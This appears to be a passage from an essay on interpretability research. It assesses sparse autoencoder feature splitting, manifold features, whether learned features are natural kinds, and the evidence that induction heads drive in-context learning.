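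GPT-4o-mini could use the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents to pick that latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, and replacing their directions with the closest ones from such a dictionary worsened the results only slightly.

But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. In the animal example, half of the squared length of (a + d)/√2 comes from the shared direction a, and the rest is specific to dogs. A meta-latent for "animal" would explain only the first half. The Einstein latent might likewise contain something specific to Einstein that can't be broken down. The meta-SAE also has its own sparsity limit, so its meta-latents may be combinations too. The experiment is good evidence that many latents aren't basic units,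 but it doesn't establish what the basic units are.

### Straight directions and curved features

The microscope view also fails if a feature has no smallest parts. Some models represent days of the week and months on circles, and Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2023 that such shapes might explain why splitting continues. Each feature an autoencoder learns has a single direction, so the autoencoder needs several features to approximate a curve.

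Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the autoencoder uses one latent at a time. With 8 evenly spaced latents, the average squared error is about 5 per cent of the squared radius. With 16 it is 1.3 per cent, and with 32 it is 0.3 per cent. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter but never eliminates it. Four latents could reconstruct the circle exactly by pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes. However, sparsity favours the approximation, because the exact solution would usually have two latents active and an average L1 penalty of 1.27 instead of about 1.

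Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this problem for curves and surfaces in general, which they call manifolds. They distinguish three ways for latents to represent one:

- In compact capture, the same small group of latents is active everywhere on the manifold, and their values act as coordinates.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own region, like a tile, with almost no overlap.
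- In dilution, many latents cover overlapping regions, and no small group is enough to reconstruct the whole manifold.

The first experiment used TopK autoencoders trained on artificial activations made from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. With very few active latents, the manifolds shattered. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active latents, and larger numbers led to dilution.

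They then trained five designs, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. On average, these autoencoders used many more latents to reconstruct a manifold than it had dimensions, which fits the dilution pattern. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and fired every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, gives the example of temperature in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* A latent labelled as cold weather fires at one end of the temperature curve, and one labelled as extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the model represents temperature on a single scale.

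Latents that cover the same manifold can point in very different directions, so comparing directions is a poor way to group them. Bhalla and colleagues grouped them more successfully using statistics on which latents fire together and which exclude each other. This recovered the manifolds for temperature and colour, and revealed an unfamiliar one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. The difference in directions also complicates the stitching result. If three latents cover a circle at 120-degree intervals, a new one halfway between two of them has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with both. Leask and colleagues' rule would count it as novel, although it only adds detail to a feature that the smaller dictionary already covered.

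### Each design favours a different geometry

The type of autoencoder also affects which features it can find. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the region of activation space in which each latent is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents for each activation. Whether a latent is active therefore depends on the others, which allows more flexible regions, but the fixed number suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

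The team tested both limits on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent fires on every example of a concept and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a concept that a flat boundary could isolate, but at most 0.5 on one that it could not. In the other test, five concepts had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a concept's variance only when k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions, whereas the other designs used more latents for concepts with more dimensions.

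Hindupur and colleagues also built SpaDE, a design that activates latents according to their distance from the activation. It scored 1 on both concepts in the first test, but it has its own bias towards concepts that are far apart, and it can produce latents that are too specialised. They don't present it as the best design for every purpose. The clusters were mutually exclusive, unlike many concepts in language, so the exact scores may not carry over to language models. Still, when a dictionary lacks a feature, the autoencoder's design is one of the auxiliary assumptions that could be at fault.

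### Was splitting a prediction?

Superposition predicts part of what researchers found. If a layer stores more features than a small dictionary can hold, a larger one should find some that the small one missed, and stitching confirms this. Splitting doesn't follow from this argument, because the new latents represent what an old one already covered. The toy models had mostly suggested that features spread out evenly to avoid interference. Bricken and colleagues instead found tight clusters of similar directions, and concluded that their earlier picture was "missing something crucial". They proposed that features cluster when they occur together or have similar effects on the output. This revision is reasonable, but they made it to explain splitting after observing it.

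Lakatos would ask whether the revision led to new predictions. One prediction of the conjecture that there is a finite, idealised set of features is that SAEs beyond some size should find no new features. Reconstruction error should then stop falling, extra latents should stay unused or duplicate others, and meta-SAEs should no longer find parts shared between latents.

Leask and colleagues' dictionaries hadn't reached that point. The first doubling, from 768 latents, cut the squared error by 18 per cent, and the last, to 98,304, still cut it by 6 per cent. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the number of latents in use grew from about 1 million in the smallest dictionary to almost 12 million in the largest, so the high share of unused latents in the largest doesn't show that a limit was near. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce that share. They also found that rarer concepts need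 larger dictionaries, so even a finite set could take a very long time to run out.

The failure to find a point where splitting stops is therefore weak evidence against the conjecture. We would also expect splitting to continue if the autoencoder keeps merging features, since 1,000 features can form 499,500 pairs. Bricken and colleagues allowed that, on some versions of superposition, the correct number of features may not be well defined. Those versions don't imply that splitting should stop at any particular point, so continued splitting can't support them.

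A sharper test would follow one concept as the dictionary grows. If the concept is a smooth circle and only one of its latents is active at a time, each doubling of those latents should cut the reconstruction error to about a quarter, however many there already are. If the concept is a finite family of features, the error should drop to almost nothing once every combination that occurs in the text has a latent.

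## Whether learned features are natural kinds

A dictionary whose latents keep splitting might still describe real divisions in a model, or it might impose convenient ones. Philosophers have long had a similar dispute about scientific categories. Realists think that good categories correspond to natural kinds, groupings that exist whether or not anyone has a word for them, while conventionalists think that our categories mostly reflect our own interests. *Natural Kinds* (Khalidi, 2023) introduces the dispute with diagrams of how American and British butchers cut up a cow. The cuts differ, but neither set is more correct than the other.

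The dispute about features concerns the model's internal states. Dogs may form a natural kind even if no single state in a model represents them. A kind of feature would be made up of occasions, such as all the times a certain latent is active, and the question is whether these occasions have anything else in common. For comparison, chemists could group together the elements whose English names begin with B, but they would learn nothing else about an element by knowing it was in that group.

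### What would make a feature a kind

Essentialists hold that all members of a kind, and nothing else, share certain properties, usually internal ones. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made this view influential in the 1970s. Kripke argued that gold is the element with atomic number 79, so a metal with a different atomic number isn't gold, even if it looks like gold. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, and argued that this liquid wouldn't be water.

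A rotated copy of a transformer computes the same function as the original using different directions, so a particular direction can't be essential to any feature the two share. This rules out the obvious candidate for a feature's essence. Biological species don't fit essentialism well either, since no genetic sequence is found in all members of a species and nowhere else.

Richard Boyd proposed a looser account, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism holds together. Cells typically grow, respond to stimuli and get energy from glucose because of how their parts work together, but a cell can lack one of these abilities and still be a cell. For a latent, the cluster might include the contexts in which it fires, the earlier latents that trigger it and the tokens it promotes. For the latent to count as a kind, something in the weights would have to explain why these properties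 occur together.

Khalidi doesn't require kinds to have an underlying mechanism, because electrons are a kind and, as far as we know, have no inner workings. He treats kinds as nodes in causal networks, meaning properties or groups of properties that regularly cause many others. An atomic number of 4, for example, helps cause beryllium's rigidity and its melting point of 1,560 kelvins. If a learned feature is a kind in this sense, changing it should have a range of regular effects. Khalidi also accepts functional kinds, whose members share a causal role but not a structure. Some thermostats contain a strip of two metals and others an electrical sensor, but all of them switch the heating on when a room gets cold.

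In 1991, Daniel Dennett proposed a less demanding standard, by which a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every item. His example was the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. A "glider" is a shape of five "on" squares that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who tracks gliders can predict much of what happens without calculating every square, though some predictions fail when gliders collide with other shapes. Dennett accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same data, make different errors, and both be describing something real.

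Sparse autoencoders seem to meet Dennett's standard easily. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents that describe each 768-number activation in GPT-2 with 64 active latents and explain 89 per cent of the variance. Specifying which latents are active takes about 600 bits, as much as 19 more 32-bit numbers. But any other dictionary that reconstructed the activations as well with as few latents would also meet the standard, so it can't settle which of two such dictionaries is right.

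The stricter accounts suggest tougher tests. If a kind exists independently of how researchers look for it, different methods should find it. Its instances should share causes and effects, and what researchers learn from some instances should hold for new ones. Philosophers call a category that supports such inferences projectible. "Beryllium" is projectible because we can infer a sample's melting point from the fact that it is beryllium, whereas we can infer very little else about a plant from the fact that it has pink flowers.

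### Different seeds, different dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same model and text, in the same order, and varied only the random seed that sets the autoencoder's initial weights. If a model had a unique set of features and autoencoders reliably found it, the dictionaries should have matched. The forum post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* criticizes the view that models have such a set.

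Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one pairing between the latents of two dictionaries. They ran it once on the directions that detect the latents and once on the directions that the latents write. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of them. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared about 30 per cent.

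Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it fired. Its closest available match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 and fired on fragments of longer words. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. A single dictionary therefore does not list everything autoencoders can find, let alone everything the model represents.

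Some of the disagreement comes from too little training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 per cent of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. Reconstruction quality approached the reference's much sooner, so two dictionaries can reconstruct about equally well without containing the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the latents will match with enough data, provided that training finds a best solution and all the best solutions contain the same latents. Realism about latents depends on this last condition, which the theorem assumes rather than proves.

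More training doesn't remove the disagreement entirely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent reappeared in the others. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning that at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries had a similar latent. About 10 per cent were unstable, appearing in at most 5 per cent of the others. With up to 10 billion tokens of training, the unstable share levelled off at around 8 per cent.

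The stable latents, which reappear across seeds, are better candidates for natural kinds. Removing them damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a number chosen to roughly offset how rarely the unstable latents fire. When the team repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, but some written descriptions of the latents still scored well. Reappearance across seeds is therefore considerably better evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned than a convincing description, which is weak evidence.

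A latent that appears with every seed may still be an artifact of the training method. Every Mercator map makes Greenland look about as large as Africa, and an L1 penalty that rewards merging "animal" with "dog" may similarly produce the merged latent whatever the seed. The ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty were the most stable in the study, with up to 81 per cent of their latents stable, but they explained less of the variance than TopK dictionaries with about as many active latents. The evidence that a latent is real is stronger if it also appears under a different training objective.

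### Subspaces as kinds

Two dictionaries can have no latents in common and still capture the same structure. Suppose one training run produces three latents spaced evenly around a circle, and another produces three that fall in the gaps between them. Under Paulo and Belrose's rule, none of these latents would count as shared, although both sets span the same plane and reconstruct the circle equally well.

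Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial activations with known features to show that dictionaries trained with different seeds can recover much of the same plane but represent it with different latents. The activations had 32 dimensions and were made from 100 features, of which 80 pointed in many different directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also recovered much of the plane, but latents for the 20 features in it reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time. Dictionaries trained on GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. Their unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of one dictionary's unstable latents described another dictionary's unstable latents almost as well as that dictionary's own main directions did.

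In such cases the subspace may be the natural kind, and the latents' directions may be only coordinates for it. French sailors once measured longitude from Paris and British sailors from Greenwich, so they gave the same island different longitudes while agreeing on where it was. If many unshared latents are like this, the 30 per cent figure understates how much the dictionaries for Llama agree. Goodfire makes the related point that latents that together describe a curved feature can serve as its coordinates without being the most natural ones.

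However, GPT-2's unstable subspace is far too large to be a single feature, and so a single kind. Gerasimov and colleagues measure its effective size as 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 per cent of the variance on average. To find kinds within it, researchers would have to divide it into smaller parts and show that each has its own causes and effects. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their artificial example shows one way for unstable latents to arise, and that others may arise differently. Some could be rare features that only a few training runs find.

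Dividing up a subspace also requires deciding what the parts are for. Williams and colleagues argue that decomposing a network isn't a purely empirical task, because it depends on what counts as a good explanation. The forum post *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* raises a related problem with defining features as the basic operations of the algorithm a network implements, which is that there may be no single algorithm it truly implements. Khalidi would reply that choosing a question doesn't make the answer a convention, since photosynthesis would exist even if no botanists were interested in studying it.

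### The same features in different models

A feature that appears in models with different weights is less likely to be an accident of one dictionary or one training run. Olah and colleagues claimed in *Zoom In* that similar features form across networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Universality* with Pythia-160M and Mamba, a model of similar size that has no attention heads and carries information forward in a running memory. They trained dictionaries on every layer of both models, then matched each Pythia latent with the Mamba latent whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million tokens.

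The average correlation between Pythia and the model with a different architecture was 0.74. It was 0.76 between Pythia and a copy trained from a different seed, and 0.81 between two sets of dictionaries for the same copy of Pythia. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation by only 0.02 more than retraining the same one did. Retraining the dictionaries alone lowered it from 1 to 0.81, so much of the apparent difference between models may come from the autoencoders.

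Choosing the best match from almost 600,000 Mamba latents makes a high correlation more likely, but the same search among individual neurons found almost no similarity. A more serious problem is that the closest matches were mostly latents for single tokens, such as a prefix or a punctuation mark. The two models used the same tokenizer and training data, so almost any method would probably find latents for common tokens in both. Matches between more complex latents mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

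Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether latents are arranged similarly in different models even if the latents themselves don't match exactly. They paired latents by correlation, then compared their relative positions using measures that ignore rotation. The arrangements were very similar in the middle layers of several pairs of models. But the team kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their most activating tokens and removed latents for punctuation and spaces, which raised the scores. The result therefore applies only to latents that have counterparts, and doesn't show how much of each model those latents cover.

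A feature that recurs in this way would be a functional kind, because models of different widths can't share a direction. Khalidi describes a biological parallel. Arctic cod and an unrelated group of Antarctic fish both make antifreeze proteins, but with different genes. Biologists treat these as the same kind of protein because they do the same job, so the important question about recurring features is whether they do the same job in each model.

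In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on whether learned features are natural kinds. They trained one dictionary of latents for four models with about a billion parameters each, from four different developers, and gave each model its own weights for detecting and writing the latents. The shared dictionary explained 97 per cent as much variance as separate dictionaries. When 128 latents were selected for each model on the same piece of text, an average of 59 were common to all four. Some of this overlap arose because training had pushed the models to use the same latents.

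Similar effects on the output are a better test because training didn't directly reward them. Increasing a shared latent pushed every model towards the same concept, but latents that detected particular tokens steered none of them. Scores for each latent's effect on the output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models, whereas scores for how well a description fitted the latent had correlations above 0.9. The shared latents seem to respond to much the same things in each model but play only partly similar roles.

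### From observation to intervention

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and intervening on it must change what the network does. Barez and colleagues set much the same conditions for a feature. Neither condition requires the concept to be one that people already have. Image classifiers seem to use some predictive textures that people don't, and these might also be natural kinds.

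*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that researchers usually choose latents whose activity correlates with a behaviour on ordinary prompts, then change those latents to change the behaviour. Suppose an activation's second coordinate, x₂, is zero on every prompt they examined. The rules "output = x₁" and "output = x₁ + 5x₂" then fit the observations equally well. But if a latent writes in the direction (0.8, 0.6), adding it raises the output by 0.8 under the first rule and by 3.8 under the second.

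Researchers face a problem of projectibility when they draw conclusions about new cases from a latent's past activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the contexts in which a latent fires do not always predict the effect of changing it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* suggests that one latent can have different functions in different contexts. If a latent reflects a correlation between gender and profession, for example, changing it might have the expected effect on typical text but not on text where the correlation is absent.

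More recent evidence is better for latents. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) changed the method for choosing their labels. With the new labels, steering with latents worked about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that had outperformed it on the AxBench benchmark. Some of the earlier failures may have come from bad labels. A mislabeled latent could still be a natural kind, as whales were when people classified them as fish. The result suggests that some latents support predictions about interventions, but researchers still have to check each one outside the contexts in which they found it.

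### Nested levels and cross-cutting divisions

Someone who believes that latents are kinds might reply that splitting is harmless, because biological groups also come in levels. A honeybee is also a bee, an insect and an animal, and biologists don't have to decide which of these is the real kind. Likewise, uranium-235 and uranium-238 are both kinds of uranium. On this view, a larger dictionary classifies the same things more finely.

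The reply works if latents form a nested hierarchy, with every narrow group entirely inside a broader one. There is some sign of this. Lan and colleagues mention that the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contained a cluster of latents for diseases, with smaller clusters inside it for specific diseases such as flu.

However, feature absorption breaks the analogy with biological taxonomy. An "animal" latent can stop firing on dogs once the dictionary has a latent for dogs, whereas a dog is still an animal after a zoologist classifies it as a dog. This makes the "animal" latent a poor basis for induction. Differences in taxonomic level also can't explain why dictionaries of the same size differ when only the random seed changes.

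The reply fails if the divisions cut across each other, meaning that two groups overlap but neither contains the other. Khalidi's example is a honeybee larva, a lobster larva and an adult lobster. "Larva" covers the first two and "lobster" covers the last two. A larger dictionary might have a latent for lobster larvae, but there would be no fact about whether it had split off from "lobster" or from "larva".

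Paulo and Belrose's latents include a possible case of cross-cutting categories. In one dictionary, a latent responded to "the" and other common words in formal and legal writing. Its partner in another dictionary responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Legal writing and punctuation cut across each other, since a comma in a contract belongs to both categories, a comma in a novel belongs only to punctuation, and the word "licence" in a contract belongs only to legal writing. But the cosine similarity between these latents was only 0.27, and Paulo and Belrose chose pairs in which one description worked well and the other badly. The example shows what a cross-cutting division would look like, but not how common such divisions are.

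Other divisions may have no fixed boundaries. Bhalla and colleagues compare latents that cover a curved feature to neurons in the brain that each respond to part of a range and together indicate the exact value. The rainbow is a real range of wavelengths, but Newton chose to divide it into seven colours and could have chosen six or eight.

Divisions can be real even when they cut across each other. Chemists group ice with liquid water by composition and with table salt by physical state, and they use both classifications because each supports predictions that the other doesn't. Two dictionaries that divide a model's activations differently could likewise both be right, but only if the latents in each had regular effects and supported predictions about new cases.

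## Induction heads and the predictions drawn from them

Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that what followed it will come next. They have supported more predictions about new cases than most latents have, because researchers know how they work. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behaviour when a model reads a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's score. Because the tokens are random, a head can't succeed by relying on which words usually go together.

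### A circuit of two heads

If each word in the text "Then Mrs Potter met Mrs" is one token, an induction head should raise the score of "Potter" as the next word. In the usual mechanism, the induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer.

The earlier head, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token there into the current position's running sum. The running sum at "Potter" then records both that the token is "Potter" and that the previous token was "Mrs".

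At the final "Mrs", the induction head's query describes the current token, while its keys are computed from what the previous-token head wrote to the stream. The query therefore matches the key at "Potter". Suppose this match scores 5 and the other four positions score 0. "Potter" then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or 97 per cent, of the attention. The head's values carry the attended token, so the head copies "Potter" to the final position and raises its score as the next token. This is an example of K-composition, in which an earlier head's output changes a later head's keys.

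Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research checked this description in two-layer models by replacing the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Scherlis reports that exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the loss that removing the previous-token head would have caused. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact matches and to the first token) recovered about 65 per cent. Letting the rule also match the last two tokens raised this to about 75 per cent. The simple account therefore explains almost all of the previous-token head's effect, but leaves about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

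GPT-2 seems to have a second mechanism for induction. At the final "Mrs", an earlier head attends to the first "Mrs" and copies its position, 2. The induction head shifts this by one and attends to position 3, where "Potter" is. This version uses Q-composition and works only in models that add position information to the residual stream. Induction heads, like thermostats, are thus defined by what they do rather than how they do it. The version with a previous-token head still appears in new designs, including the small models in *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), which replace the standard attention rule.

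### Why one layer is not enough

In a model's first layer, the key at "Potter" depends only on the word "Potter" and its position. If the text were "Then Mr Potter met Mrs", that key would be the same. A first-layer head therefore can't use the fact that "Mrs" came before "Potter" to give it a higher score. Some earlier step has to bring that information to the position.

This argument concerns a single head, and a one-layer model could combine many heads. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that such a model would have to be very large. Let h be the number of heads, m the number of dimensions, p the number of bits used to store each value and n the length of the text. If a one-layer transformer always gives the right answer, h·m·p must grow at least in proportion to n. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of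 heads and dimensions, and with p growing only as the logarithm of n.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If only Alice can send messages, she must send at least k bits, because with fewer she would have to send the same message for two different lists.

Alice and Bob now build a text together. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants, a zero before each of the others, and another question mark at the end. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the text is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The induction task at the final question mark is to output the symbol that followed the earlier one, which is the bit Bob wants.

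In a one-layer model, the keys and values at Alice's positions don't depend on anything Bob wrote. For each head, Alice can therefore summarize her tokens by sending the weighted average of their values (m numbers) and their total weight (one number). Bob combines this with his own tokens to work out the model's answer. The message takes h·m·p bits, up to a constant factor, and must be at least k bits long, where k is about n/2. The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can carry Bob's question mark into the position of Alice's bit.

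The theorem shows how the required size grows, but it is too weak to settle what ordinary models can do. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and a context window of 8,192 tokens. With 16-bit numbers, h·m·p is about 147,000 for one layer, so the theorem as stated, which assumes an alphabet of three symbols, doesn't rule out a solution.

Experiments have found that one-layer models fail in practice. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, trained models to read a list of paired symbols and recall the partner of each symbol they were asked about. One-layer attention models scored about 2 per cent, and making them wider didn't help. Even the narrowest two-layer model solved the hardest version of the task.

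### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues then proposed a much bolder hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning is improvement from material in the prompt, without any change to the weights. Some researchers measure it by giving a model a few examples of a task and testing it on a new example. Others compare the loss early and late in a text, since a model that uses its context should predict later tokens better.

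Olsson and colleagues chose the second method and subtracted the average loss at the 500th token from the average loss at the 50th. They picked these positions somewhat arbitrarily, but other choices led to the same conclusions. They measured the difference in nats, the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A difference of 0.4 nats means the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the later position.

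If induction heads produce most of this gain, the two should appear together during training. The team studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and saved copies of each as it trained. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training (1 to 3 billion in the small models), the gain rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also showed a bump, the only stretch in which the loss did not fall at a steadily slowing rate. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

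Individual predictions changed as one would expect. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got much better at finishing "The Dursleys" after it had already appeared. They got worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before. The second change is more telling, because almost any improvement in a model might help with a repeated name, but few would make it worse at a new one. However, both examples come from a single passage, which the team chose as an illustration.

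The coincidence in timing was a less risky prediction than it looks. According to Olsson and colleagues, Chris Olah first noticed the bump in a two-layer model and then connected it to in-context learning, so for that model the hypothesis came after the observation. Finding the same pattern in other models was a real test, but they were not fully independent, because all those trained on one dataset saw the same text in the same order. Small models trained on a second dataset, made up only of books, showed the same pattern. The larger models also had only 14 or 15 saved copies each, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. The whole phase change took about one doubling, so its timing in these models can't be measured very precisely.

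A common cause could also explain the timing. Models might learn at that point to combine layers through the residual stream, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form at once. The timing is strong evidence that the two changes are connected, but it does little to show that one causes the other.

The gain was also strangely similar in a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The larger models predicted better at every position, but most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens. Cutting the loss by another 0.4 nats is probably harder when it starts lower, so large models may use other mechanisms later in training even though their score stays flat. The case for induction heads is therefore stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

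In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider found that batch size and context length predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size. This may explain why such different models changed at about the same time. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) traced the drop in loss on a minimal task to the formation of the induction head. But Okpekpe and Orvieto saw a similar bump in one-layer models that never learned to recall, so a bump alone doesn't show that a model has working induction heads.

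### The smeared-key experiment

To get beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An ordinary transformer needs two layers for induction only because each key has to contain information about the previous token. They therefore let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one:

k′ⱼ = σ(α)·kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))·kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j, and k′ⱼ is the "smeared" key that replaces it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts α separately for each head. The first token has no predecessor, so it keeps its ordinary key.

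In "Then Mrs Potter met Mrs", suppose that the query from the final "Mrs" scores 5 against an ordinary key for "Mrs" and 0 against any other. Without smearing, the head attends almost entirely to the two occurrences of "Mrs", and "Potter" gets 0.3 per cent of its attention. If σ(α) is 0.2, the smeared key at "Potter" scores 0.8 × 5 = 4, each "Mrs" scores 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the other words score 0. "Potter" then gets 88 per cent of the attention. The values are not smeared, so the head copies "Potter", and one head in one layer can do what the two-head circuit does.

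If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper ones might do so earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several large contributors, part of the gain in deeper models should come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues trained models with smeared keys alongside ordinary ones of the same size. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, unlike the ordinary one. Of the two-layer models, the one with smeared keys went through it earlier. They say that larger models behaved the same way, but present results only for one and two layers.

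Meehl would ask how likely this would have been if induction heads were not the main cause. The one-layer result seems fairly unlikely in that case. Smearing adds one parameter per head, or 12 in a one-layer model, so the extra parameters can't explain the result. The result also counts against the common cause suggested above, because a one-layer model can't combine layers.

But smearing gives every head access to pairs of neighbouring tokens, which might help with much more than induction. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested a similar design that mixes in the previous token's value as well as its key. A single layer of this design learned induction perfectly, and much faster than two ordinary layers did. It was no better than ordinary attention at memorising about 200 three-token sequences, so mixing in the previous token doesn't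 help with every task that involves neighbouring tokens. However, in a model with 2.9 billion parameters it also raised scores on a test of general knowledge from 30.4 to 32.2 per cent, even when the test gave no multiple-choice options to compare, so the benefits may go beyond induction.

Okpekpe and Orvieto got a similar result with a short convolution, which blends each position with its neighbours. The convolution raised one-layer accuracy on their recall task from 2 to 99 per cent, and blending only the keys was enough. *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer* (2024) proves that one attention layer can solve such a task if its keys are shifted by one position. These results leave little doubt that one-layer models fail at recall because they lack access to the previous token. They don't show how much of the gain on ordinary text comes from recall.

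The prediction about deeper models was less risky. Olsson and colleagues said only that the change might come earlier, and almost any modification that made learning easier could have had that effect. They didn't predict how large the gain would be or when it would appear, and they trained each model only once.

As a rough guide, suppose that if induction heads were not the main cause, the one-layer result would have a 20 per cent chance of occurring and, given that, the two-layer result would have a 60 per cent chance. The chance of both would be 12 per cent, so if the hypothesis made both certain, seeing them would multiply the odds in its favour by about 8. This is good evidence about small models but much weaker evidence about large ones, because these results would have been about as likely if large models relied on something else.

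### Removing the heads

Ablation tests the hypothesis more directly. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on small models, each time removing one head's output and measuring the loss again. They kept all the attention patterns as they were in the intact model, so removing a previous-token head, for example, would not stop the induction head from attending to the right place. The test therefore measures the effect of what a head copies, but not the head's influence on where later heads attend.

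In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. This result is easy to interpret because the models have no MLP layers. The only path that bypasses the attention heads is the direct one from the current token, which can't use earlier context, so any in-context learning has to come from the heads.

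MLP layers make ablations harder to interpret. Removing a head might disturb neurons that normally receive its output, even if the head contributes nothing useful. Or an MLP layer might combine information from two heads but work nearly as well with one. In a six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head had the opposite of the usual effect, which the team could not explain.

The measure of in-context learning can also mislead. Removing most of the other heads in the small models increased the score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of the language or from the context. If an ablation damages that general knowledge, context can improve the predictions more, so the gap in loss between early and late tokens widens even though the model has got worse.

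Removing one head at a time can also miss the contribution of heads that back one another up. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) describes two-layer models trained to label images from examples in the prompt, which had several induction heads in the second layer. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. That head could reach about 98 per cent accuracy with all the others in its layer removed, and the others could do as well without it. If the language models had similar backups, the ablations would have underestimated the contribution of induction heads, so the possibility of backups doesn't weaken the positive results.

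### From small models to large ones

The evidence from large models is of a different kind. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that met the definition of an induction head on random tokens but also performed more abstract tasks. One helped translate between English, French and German. As the model produced the German version of a sentence, this head attended to the words in the earlier versions whose meaning should come next. On random tokens, it gave 85 per cent of its attention to the token an induction head should attend to.

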